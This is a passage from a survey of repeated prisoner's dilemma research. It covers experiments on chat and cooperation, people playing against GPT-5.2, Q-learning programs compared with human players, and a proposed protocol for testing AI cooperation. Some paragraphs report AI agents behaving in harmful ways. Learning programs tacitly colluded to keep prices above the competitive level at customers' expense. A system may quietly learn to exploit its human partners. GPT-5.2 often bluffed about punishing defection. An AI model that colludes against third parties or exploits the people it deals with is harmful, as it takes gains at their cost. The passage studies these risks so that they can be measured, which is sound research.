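The discussions also cast doubt on the strategies that researchers infer from choices. Teams made a simple plan for the first few rounds and then improvised, seldom planning for every possibility. Strategy frequency estimation put more weight on versions of Tit-for-Tat, and less on versions of Grim, than the conversations supported. Teams that appeared to be playing Tit-for-Tat were often improvising to persuade the other team to cooperate.

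### One conversation or many

If talk only helps people agree on a plan, one conversation at the start should be enough. Dvorak and Fehrler compared one conversation with many in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2018, final version published in 2024). At the University of Konstanz, 458 people played seven supergames each, with the payoffs and δ given above. One group could not chat, a second chatted for two minutes before the first round, and a third had the same two-minute chat plus 40 seconds of chat before every later round.

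In this noisy game, the computer reversed a player's move with probability 10 percent, and the partner's payoff depended on the reversed move. This changes the expected payoffs to T = 35, R = 27, P = 19 and S = 3, which raises SizeBAD from 0.27 to 0.40 even if players can see their partner's intended move. Dvorak and Fehrler also ran versions in which players could not see the intended move, and SizeBAD was much higher in those.

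| What players see of the partner's choice | SizeBAD | Rise in cooperation from one chat | Fall over 11 rounds with one chat | Fall over 11 rounds with chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and final move | 0.40 | 53 points | 10 points | None |
| Final move only; both players see both final moves | 0.76 | 39 points | 31 points | 8 points |
| Final move only; neither sees how their own move came out | 0.77 | 44 points | 35 points | Less than 1 point |

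A single chat greatly increased cooperation in all three versions, including the two in which cooperating required more than 75 percent confidence that the partner would cooperate. Much of the increase appeared in the first round, and in almost every pair someone proposed that both cooperate. This fits a reduction in strategic uncertainty, but Dvorak and Fehrler did not ask people for their beliefs, and feeling committed could also raise cooperation from the first round.

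When players could not see each other's intentions and could chat only once, cooperation declined over time. Few pairs had agreed on what to do if something went wrong, and threats of punishment were rare. When players could talk again after the first apparent defection, they exchanged information about moves and payoffs, expressed disappointment and sometimes accused each other of cheating, which was usually enough to keep them cooperating. In the version where players could not see how their own move had come out, those whose move had come out as a defection claimed in 31 percent of cases that they had chosen to cooperate, and three-quarters of these claims were true.

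The best evidence that repeated chat helps players restore cooperation comes from rounds after a player had defected and the partner had also defected, or seemed to have. In the last three supergames of the two versions without visible intentions, players who could chat before every round returned to cooperation 34 and 37 percent of the time, compared with 14 and 7 percent for those who had chatted only once. With visible intentions, the rates were 75 percent and zero, but the 75 percent is very rough because so few pairs reached this point.

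In theory, the chance to make up could also undermine cooperation. If two Grim players can talk after a defection, both would rather start afresh than defect forever, so the threat of permanent defection no longer deters cheating. Dvorak and Fehrler describe an equilibrium that avoids this problem when intentions are visible. The player who cheated cooperates for one round while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. The cheated player expects 35 points from that round but only 27 from forgiving at once, so she has no reason to skip it. Players hardly ever proposed such a complicated scheme, but chatting every round still raised cooperation.

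Sharing information does not always increase cooperation. In *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring*, players could report after each round what they had seen of their partner's move. The option to report made cooperation more likely when the return to cooperation was low, but had no significant effect when it was high.

### A language model as partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos adapted this design for an AI partner and removed the noise. They recruited 234 people at two British universities. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model from December 2025, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The model started each of the seven supergames with no memory of earlier ones. The table shows participants' own cooperation.

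| Partner and chat | Participants | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| AI, one chat before round 1 | 72 | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of supergames with or without chat, so the increase came from the people.

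Before the first round, the AI almost always promised to cooperate and warned that it would punish defection. In 98 percent of these chats it stated a recognisable rule, most often Tit-for-Tat, while people did so in only 21 percent. Chatting with the AI was therefore close to reading its strategy. Most students also cooperated at a high δ in *Facing the Grim Truth*, where they knew that a computer was playing Grim. This makes reduced uncertainty the most likely explanation, but 39 percent of participants' own messages before round 1 also contained a promise, which they may have felt bound to keep. To separate these explanations, researchers could let some people read the AI's message without replying, and let others write to an AI that doesn't answer.

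Chatting before every round added less than one point, whereas in Dvorak and Fehrler's data for visible intentions it raised cooperation from 79 to 90 percent. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that an AI which rarely defects first leaves little cooperation for further chat to repair. But noise in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment could also explain the difference. With a 10 percent error rate, at least one move goes wrong in 19 percent of rounds (1 − 0.9²) even if both players mean to cooperate, which gives them accidents to discuss that players without noise don't have. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of people who play without noise and chat only once, which Anwar and Georgalos's experiment did not include.

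Chat seemed to soften the response to a defection. Without chat, the AI nearly always punished, for 2.4 rounds on average. With chat before every round, punishment fell to an average of 0.85 rounds. The player offering peace, usually the AI, typically said it would defect once more and then return to cooperation if the other player cooperated meanwhile. Dvorak and Fehrler had worked out almost exactly this plan in theory.

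### Why silent play falls short

Without chat, participants defected on 42 percent of opening moves, although they needed only 27 percent confidence to cooperate and the AI almost always opened with cooperation. Someone who always defected against a partner playing Tit-for-Tat could expect 105 points instead of 150, a difference worth £3.60 if the computer picked that supergame for payment.

People are about as hesitant with each other. In the Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) treatment with the same SizeBAD, 61 percent of opening moves were cooperative. Anwar and Georgalos's participants played only seven supergames and were still learning. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three supergames to 52 percent in the last three.

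SizeBAD also reflects only one reason to defect, the fear of meeting a defector. A participant who sees the AI open with cooperation every time has little to fear, but may conclude that it will tolerate being cheated. The AI's messages addressed the fear by promising cooperation and the temptation to cheat by threatening punishment. Nobody has yet tested whether the promise or the threat mattered more.

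### Do people cooperate less with machines?

Anwar and Georgalos recount a 2021 study in which Karpus and colleagues found that people in one-shot games expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. If so, people cooperated less because they cared less about the partner, and reassuring them about its intentions would not change that. But Crandall and colleagues had reported in 2018 that ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and a program, bringing it to about the level of human pairs.

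A machine partner usually differs from a person both in being a machine and in how it plays. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, separated these two differences with 1,847 online participants who could not chat. Some played other people, and some played an "imitator" that copied the recorded choices of human players in similar situations. The rest played an "optimizer" that had learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible against the imitator. All participants knew which kind of partner they had. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. The table shows how often participants cooperated in round 1, leaving out the first three of ten supergames.

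| δ | SizeBAD | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimizer | Optimizer's own first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 41% | 26% | 10% | Always defect |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | 30% | 8% | Always defect |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | 65% | 57% | Always cooperate |

The imitator played much as people do, but participants cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less often. This is the clearest evidence here that people are reluctant to cooperate with machines as such. That reluctance may not reflect distrust, because the experimenters kept whatever the algorithms earned. Participants probably knew that no person would receive the money, so those who cooperate partly out of kindness had less reason to do so.

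The optimizer's results have more to do with how it played. At the two lower values of δ it never opened with cooperation, and participants learned not to either. At δ = 0.85 it always opened with cooperation, but only 57 percent of participants did. Participants averaged 87 points a round and the optimizer averaged 56. Since defecting on a cooperator earns 120 points and leaves the cooperator with nothing, the 31-point gap means participants exploited the optimizer in at least a quarter of all rounds. The algorithm had learned to do well against simulated players modeled on how people play each other, and real participants treated it worse than the simulated ones did.

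With chat before every round, participants cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people no longer cooperate less with a machine when they can communicate with it. Their design can't quite establish that, because no pairs of people played without chat, so it is unclear whether, without chat, participants in this game would have cooperated less with the AI than with a person. The AI was also a better partner than the average person, opening with cooperation nearly every time, compared with 83 percent of the time for people who could chat with each other. Participants could still be somewhat reluctant to cooperate with machines, with the AI's good behaviour making up for it.

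Participants also had two minutes for each chat with the AI but 40 seconds with a person. The two treatments in which people chatted with the AI took place at Lancaster, and the other two at Birmingham. A difference between student populations could easily produce an 8-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 35-point effect of chat, especially as the Birmingham students who chatted with each other cooperated in 76 percent of rounds.

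### Promises, threats and untested punishments

Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did next. When players said they would cooperate if their partner did, they kept their word in 94 to 98 percent of cases. Players who threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner had just defected. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises but often bluff about punishment.

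However, these figures combine messages from people and from the AI, and the AI did most of the talking. When chat was available before every round, people made only about 14 of the 558 threats, so the contrast mainly describes GPT-5.2. Some of its "bluffs" may also have been warnings about the next defection, made after it had decided to overlook the last one.

The evidence for promises between people is much weaker. Participants cooperated 85 percent of the time after making a promise to another person and 78 percent of the time after sending a message without one, a difference that could be due to chance. When they could chat every round, participants made promises in 27 percent of their messages to the AI and 45 percent of their messages to another person, yet they cooperated with the AI at least as much. Neither result suggests that people cooperated mainly because they felt committed.

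The partner also seemed to affect people's strategies. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that, in games with chat before every round, 40 percent of participants played Tit-for-Tat against a person and none did against the AI. An estimated 15 percent cooperated unconditionally with a person and 40 percent with the AI. Only the difference in Tit-for-Tat is statistically clear.

Even the clear part is hard to interpret, because Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation look the same until someone defects, and only 16 percent of rounds in this AI treatment came after a defection. In 95 percent of the supergames where cooperation broke down, the person had defected first. If a participant cheats once, accepts the AI's retaliation and goes straight back to cooperating, the method will tend to classify her as an unconditional cooperator who made one mistake, though she may be an opportunist who learned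 that cheating didn't benefit her.

It remains unknown how people would respond to an AI that defected. This model, with one fixed set of instructions, almost never did, and another model might be less patient or less honest. Reversing one in ten of the AI's moves, as Dvorak and Fehrler did with people's moves, would produce enough defections to see whether people punish the AI, forgive it or accept its explanation.

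## Human play as a standard for AI systems

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation more often than people do with each other. This makes it a poor imitation of a human player, but perhaps a good partner for one. Researchers who compare AI systems with people may have any of three standards in mind:

- The system cooperates as often as people do in the same game.
- Its cooperation rises and falls with δ, g and ℓ in the way that people's does.
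- When it plays with people, both sides do well and neither exploits the other.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Suppose people cooperate 20 percent of the time at δ = 1/2 and 60 percent at δ = 3/4. Three systems each play copies of themselves in both games, and then play with people at δ = 3/4.

| Invented example | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 | Rounds of mutual cooperation with a person |
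|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| System A | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| System B | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| System C | 100% | 100% | 75% |

System A cooperates 40 percent of the time on average, as people do, but its cooperation rate does not change with δ. System B's rate changes with δ by 40 percentage points, as people's does, but it cooperates less often than people in both games. System C differs from people in both respects, yet people cooperate with it more successfully than with each other.

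Researchers who use a language model as a stand-in for human subjects need it to meet the first two standards, so it should also make the mistakes people make. A system meant to work or negotiate with people must meet the third.

### The argument for copying people

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued that AI research had mostly tried to make individual agents more intelligent, and should also help people and machines "find ways to improve their joint welfare". They wrote that this would require understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. They also suggested that humanity owes its success to cooperation.

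Their goal was joint welfare, which is not the same as resembling people. To get from one to the other, one has to assume that:

1. people cooperate well enough to be worth copying;
2. laboratory results show how people in general cooperate;
3. a system that plays like people in familiar games will also do so in new ones;
4. more cooperation between the players is better for everyone.

However, people often miss the better equilibrium. In the pooled data, more than 40 percent of experienced players defected in round 1 even when cooperation was risk dominant, and all seven large groups in the minimum-effort game ended up at the worst equilibrium. A system built to match people would fail in the same way. Human results are more useful as a minimum than as a target, since a system that cooperates less than people do is missing gains that people get.

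The samples are also narrow. Most participants are students or online workers, and in *Facing the Grim Truth* even these two groups differed in how strongly they responded to δ. People also respond more strongly to δ with practice. A human cooperation rate therefore describes a particular group with a particular amount of experience.

For language models, the third assumption is the most doubtful. Their training text may include the experiments that researchers test them on, so a model could recall how people usually play, or what textbooks recommend, without working out what the payoffs imply. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) called the moves L and R to avoid the usual language of the game. They also asked for strategies that depend on the previous two rounds, which have been written about much less. All five models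 produced a cooperative equilibrium for an infinitely repeated game when strategies could depend on only one previous round, but only three did when strategies could depend on two. This could be a sign of recall, but the two-round task is also harder.

Teo found another possible sign of recall in a public goods game (*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, 2026). As expected, Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But their contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds, while people's fell, and the models did not contribute less even when Teo told them it was the last round. Teo concludes that they recognise the type of game but do not reason through it.

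The fourth assumption fails when cooperation harms someone outside the game. If two sellers each gain 10 by keeping prices high and their customers lose 30, the sellers have cooperated, but the combined result is a loss of 10. In simulations, Emilio Calvano and colleagues, and separately Timo Klein, found that simple learning programs set prices above the competitive level and responded to price cuts by temporarily lowering their own prices. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude others. A prisoner's dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, so a high cooperation rate could mean either a useful partnership or a cartel.

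### Learning programs and people in the same twelve games

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error and are similar to those in the pricing simulations. It uses the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12), with three rewards for mutual cooperation and four values of δ, making twelve treatments. The human data for eight of these came from earlier experiments. For the other four, the researchers recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, who played up to about 15 supergames each.

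A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the game. For each outcome of the previous round, s, and each move, a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted payoff from making that move now and choosing the best moves afterwards. After each round, it updates the estimate for the move it has just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the payoff from that round, s′ is the new outcome, and the maximum is over the program's next move. The learning rate α, set at 0.15, determines how much weight the latest result gets. The program usually makes the move with the higher estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random, and it explores less as training goes on.

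The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of programs per treatment. Each pair played together until neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

| Cooperation, people / programs | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| δ = 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
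| δ = 0.90 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| δ = 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve treatments, and significantly more in eight. The difference was not significant for R = 40 and R = 48 at δ = 0.90, or for R = 32 and R = 40 at δ = 0.95. Even the 41-point gap at δ = 0.90 and R = 40 was not significant, probably because there were only six independent groups of people and the pairs of programs varied widely.

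Like people, the programs generally cooperated more when δ or R was higher, but they needed much more favourable conditions to start cooperating. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, cooperation is worthwhile for a player who is only 27 percent sure that their partner is playing Grim. People cooperated 60 percent of the time in this game, while the programs almost never did. The comparison is uneven, though, because the human figures include early supergames in which people were still learning, while the programs had finished training.

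The programs also used different strategies from people. In the four treatments with new participants, strategy frequency estimation attributed 83 to 95 percent of people's play to Grim, Tit-for-Tat and their variants. The programs almost never learned Grim. Many learned win-stay-lose-shift, which people hardly use, or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs that use win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48, the strategy's share was 56 percent at δ = 0.90 and 64 percent at δ = 0.95, which helps explain why the programs cooperated less at the higher δ.

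Win-shift-lose-shift is not an equilibrium, since a player could earn 50 instead of 48 by defecting when the partner returns to cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that programs learn it partly by coincidence. While both programs are defecting, they may come to estimate that defection is worth less than cooperation, which they have hardly tried. If both then switch to cooperation at about the same time, each earns R, which reinforces cooperation after mutual defection.

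The results depend on how much the programs explore. In the main simulations, random choices alone led a program to try each move after each outcome about 20 times on average. When the researchers raised this number to 1,000, programs cooperated two to four percentage points more than people at δ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. But at δ = 0.90 and R = 40, the programs' cooperation rate fell from 39 to about 20 percent. Programs that explored this much and also remembered two or three rounds cooperated 5 to 14 points more than people in the three treatments where programs did best.

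The programs also kept the same partner throughout training, while people in these experiments change partners after each supergame. When groups of ten programs changed partners as people do, they cooperated less than 10 percent of the time unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on Grim. These groups also trained for longer, so the change of partners may not be the only cause of these differences.

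### Language models in experiments designed for people

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment with six language models released in 2024 and early 2025. It used his continuation probabilities, fixed game lengths and method of changing partners. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Player | δ = 0 | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 | Fixed length, one round |
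|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 27 | 38 | 10 |
| Average of the models | 33 | 38 | 38 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 48 | 37 | 22 |
| o1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 99 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 65 | 66 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At δ = 3/4, the models' average cooperation rate matched the human rate, but GPT-4o was the only model within 20 points of it. At δ = 0, GPT-4o cooperated more than three times as often as people. Raising δ from 0 to 3/4 increased the models' cooperation by only about 5 points on average, compared with 28 for people.

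The models also responded to wording in a way that people did not. A game with δ = 0 always lasts one round, so it gives players the same incentives as a game with a fixed length of one. People cooperated about equally often in both, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38 percent of the time in the fixed-length game and 100 percent of the time in the δ = 0 game. Zheng and colleagues suspect that merely mentioning possible future rounds encourages models to cooperate.

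The human figures are an imperfect benchmark here because they combine results from Dal Bó's two payoff tables, while Zheng and colleagues describe using only the first. With that table, people cooperated in about 18 percent of choices at δ = 1/2, so the models' average was further from human behaviour than it appears.

Matching an average can still be useful. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce average human cooperation, and uses them to make predictions for games not yet tested on people. These predictions could help researchers decide which experiments to run, though matching the average would not show that any of the simulated players behaves like a person.

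Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 was as inflexible in the prisoner's dilemma as in the battle of the sexes. In ten-round games, it never cooperated again with a partner who defected once and then cooperated in every later round. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference. Defection can be the best choice for a selfish player in a game with a known end, so GPT-4's refusal to cooperate was not necessarily wrong. But it started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. People in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment were also more forgiving when a defection could have been an accident.

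Some small models cooperate far too much to stand in for people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five models that anyone can download with people who had played 100 rounds, either with one partner or with changing partners.

| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
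| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated more than 87 percent of the time in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more when partners changed, whereas people cooperated less. However, the models' opponents in that condition had no memory, unlike the people's, and Gao and Raffo did no significance tests. They called the moves "blue" and "yellow" so that the models would not recognise the game, but these labels came from the published human experiment.

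### Newer models

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B by asking each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. When they lowered δ from 0.99 to 0.5, Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as theory and human experiments would suggest, while Claude and Llama did not change their strategies.

Other studies find that models differ in how they respond to the prospect of future rounds. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where players decided whether to help others at a cost, most models cooperated more when later rounds counted for more, especially models designed for reasoning. But *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the chance of the game ending after each round rose to 75 percent, a Gemini model always defected and an OpenAI model always cooperated.

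When Pal and colleagues told five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four cooperated throughout. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, at most 4 percent of experienced human players cooperated in a known last round. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Adding the sentence "Try to get more points than the other agent" made four of the five models defect in every round.

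The most recent models in these studies are in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In games of announced length, mostly ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48 percent.

Players with similar overall cooperation rates could still behave differently from round to round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

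Affonso compares the models' overall cooperation rates with a human average of 37 percent, but that average comes from one-round games. The models also faced different opponents. The smaller ones played each other and a set of fixed programs, while the frontier models played only the fixed programs, once per combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection, so its overall rate depends heavily on how many of its opponents were defectors.

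*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Earlier results may not apply to newer models released since these tests. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash.

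### Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner

A system that has trained with only one partner may have learned habits that nobody else shares, such as win-shift-lose-shift. Kasberger and colleagues did not pair their programs with people, but the payoffs in their study show what would happen if a program using this strategy met a person using one of the two most common human strategies. The table assumes that R = 48, both players open with cooperation and the program no longer learns.

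| Program's partner | Moves that repeat (program first) | Program's average per round | Partner's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another such program | CC, DD | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Tit-for-Tat | DC, DD, CD | 29 | 29 |
| Grim | CD, DD | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Two people playing Tit-for-Tat would each earn 48 points a round. The program does reasonably well when paired with a copy of itself, but a person using Tit-for-Tat would earn 19 fewer points a round with the program than with another Tit-for-Tat player. A person using Grim would exploit the program without meaning to.

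The same problem arises when partners want the same result. Two cooks who always work together may have settled who chops, which way to walk around the counter and where to leave the plates. If each question has two equally good answers, a cook trained in another kitchen will match them on all three only one time in eight. A system's high score with a familiar partner is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with a stranger.

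Changing partners during training is one possible remedy, but in Kasberger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas it removed most of the cooperation along with the odd strategy. In their 2025 experiment on cross-environment training, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues helped agents work with new partners by changing the task instead of the partner. A habit such as always walking clockwise around one counter is of little use in the next kitchen, so this training favours skills that work more widely.

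The agents in that experiment had no reason to cheat each other. The experiment therefore shows how a system might learn to coordinate with strangers, but not whether it would cooperate with a stranger it could exploit, or protect itself from one who tried to exploit it.

### A test protocol

A thorough test would measure all three standards separately. It could work as follows.

1. Change δ, g and ℓ one at a time. Starting from one game, the tester could make three changes that each make cooperation harder to justify:

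| Game | δ | g | ℓ | SizeBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Shorter future | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Greater temptation | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Greater loss if cheated | 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 80% |

People should play the same four games so that the tester can compare the cooperation rates and the size of each change. Experienced people would probably cooperate much less in the second and fourth games than in the first. A system whose choices depend only on whether cooperation can be an equilibrium would respond to the shorter future but not to the greater loss.

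2. Let the system play at least 20 supergames, with a new partner each time, and remember the earlier ones. GPT-5.2 started every supergame without any memory of the last, so it could not learn from experience as the people playing it could. The tester should report early and late supergames separately and use many independent groups, because early luck can push groups in the same game towards different levels of cooperation.

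3. Reverse one move in eight at random, as Fudenberg and colleagues did, and tell the players the error rate. The tester should check whether the system becomes more forgiving, as people do, and whether it resumes cooperation after punishing. It should not keep cooperating with a partner who defects every time.

4. Change the presentation without changing the incentives. The tester can rename the moves, reverse their order, translate the instructions, multiply all payoffs by ten or add a constant to them. None of this changes δ, g or ℓ. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect of payoff scale on people, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scale does affect language models. Some games should use payoffs that have never appeared in print. One version should describe the players as sellers and state what their customers lose, to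 see whether the system still cooperates when doing so harms others.

5. Pair the system with people it has never met, including people who are not students. Others should play the same games with a human partner or with a program that copies human choices, like the "imitator" in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*. All participants should come from the same pool and have the same time to chat, if chat is allowed. The tester should then compare what each side earns. If the system earns more than a human partner would but the people playing it earn less, it has become better at exploiting them, even if the cooperation rate looks normal.
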